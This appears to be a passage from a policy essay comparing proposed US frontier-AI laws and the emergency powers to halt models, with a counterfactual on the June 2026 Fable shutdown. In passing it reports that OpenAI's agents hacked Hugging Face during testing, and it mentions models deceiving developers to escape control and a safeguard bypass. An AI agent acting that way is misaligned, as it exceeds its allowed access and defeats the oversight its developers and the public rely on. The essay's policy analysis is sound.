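### Three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act shows that having a draft ready can save time in writing a bill, but doesn't speed up the politics that follow. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft on AI that would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They split it up (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) and introduced the part on frontier models on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a blog post from that week, said that seven weeks from draft to bill was fast for Congress on any subject. But in mid-September, Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing in November.

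Hashim and colleagues compared the three serious proposals that existed by December. In each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee testing, and the government could block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
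| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, legal liability for what models do to outsiders, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill's text, U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

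The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of it on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). CAISI could require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. But most of the measures would start only after 18 months, when models could already be several times more capable. The commerce secretary's power to order emergency halts would begin almost at once, so for more than a year the government could stop a model without having the new testing system to help it judge whether it should. Some of the delay is unavoidable, because a regulator has to find and train evaluators first. This is a strong practical argument for expanding CAISI now, whichever bill passes.

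None of the three is close to becoming law. Crowell & Moring expect the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier AI but consider the timing uncertain while Trump is president. Congress also hasn't settled who would handle AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

### Can preparation backfire?

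The most serious objection is that prepared powers can be misused. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan for this reason, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. In a real emergency, a president might need to cut an AI company out of military supply chains or force it to change a model, but in early 2026 the government used or threatened both measures in a contract dispute. Wilkinson and colleagues would create emergency powers anyway and rely on courts and legislators to restrain them.

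Winter and Bullock's position is safer, but a well-informed government that lacks a suitable power will probably use an unsuitable one, as the Commerce Department did in June. The alternative to a new power with limits is therefore often an old one without them, and the new power may be less dangerous. How much less dangerous it is depends on whether the courts can act quickly.

Prepared plans can also suit the wrong crisis, as Leicht warned with the example of the Maginot Line. This can happen even when legislators are responding to a specific incident. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it would apparently not have covered the breach that prompted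 it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out. The bill applies only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) and only to systems that a company offers to others, whereas the breach began in a test of an unreleased model.

A federal law drafted in advance can be narrower than the state rules it replaces. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on how developers build models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident left out models that deceive their developers to escape control, which the state laws include. If Congress had passed the draft in a panic that summer, companies might have had to report less. Trahan's revised version would let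 states keep stricter rules, which is one benefit of the June draft not passing quickly.

Preparation can also become a reason to put off rules that people need now. Winter and Bullock accept that regulation will be necessary once dangerous AI is "imminent", but they don't give a test for when that is. They published their essay in April 2026, and by June Amodei thought the time for binding tests had come. Without an agreed threshold, a government could always justify preparing for longer. The proposed CAISI guidelines would set some thresholds, but nobody would be bound to act on them. The risk is already visible in Britain. A parliamentary committee requested an AI bill in September, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come first, which would delay the bill for years if the principles take that long.

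The objection is weaker against measures that are useful even before a crisis. A duty to report incidents, for example, gives a government useful information from the first day and also prepares it for a crisis.

### June 2026 with a law in place

The shutdown of Fable is a good test of what a law prepared in advance might change. Anthropic has since given members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes. Under the bill, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent danger that met the FRONTIER Act's thresholds of over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

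Suppose this had been the law on Friday 12 June, when the department was worried about the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. The department would have gone to court instead of sending a letter. It would probably have lost if it had relied on the bypass alone, because Anthropic could show that much weaker models found the same flaws. The government's better argument would have been that a model extremely good at hacking was on public sale and that its safeguards had just failed once. The government might have met the damage threshold. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that WannaCry cost the world around $8 billion, and that attack used a flaw with a known fix.

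The judge would then have had to decide how likely such an attack was, and Anthropic would surely have wanted the government's own testers to give evidence. Fable would most likely have stayed online while Anthropic built a better filter, as it did anyway, and nobody would have had a reason to single out foreigners.

But if the bypass had been the first sign of a general failure, even a few days in court could have been too long. A law could instead allow an immediate halt, as the SAFE AI Act does, but make the order lapse after a week unless a judge extended it. Fable would have gone offline that Friday evening, as it really did, and the department would have had until the next Friday to prove its case. Customers would still have lost access that week, but probably not for nineteen days. This design seems better for hacking risks, since a company can switch a model back on but can't undo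 a successful attack on a hospital.

Neither version would have helped if officials could still use export law, because they would have been tempted to send the letter rather than face a test they might fail. Anthropic's draft deals with part of this by barring every other federal agency from suspending a model. The company has an obvious interest in that clause, but limits on a new power do little good while officials can still use an older power without limits. The clause wouldn't stop the White House from asking a company to cooperate voluntarily, as it asked OpenAI two weeks later. OpenAI might well have agreed anyway, but it would have known that the government would have to go to court if it refused.
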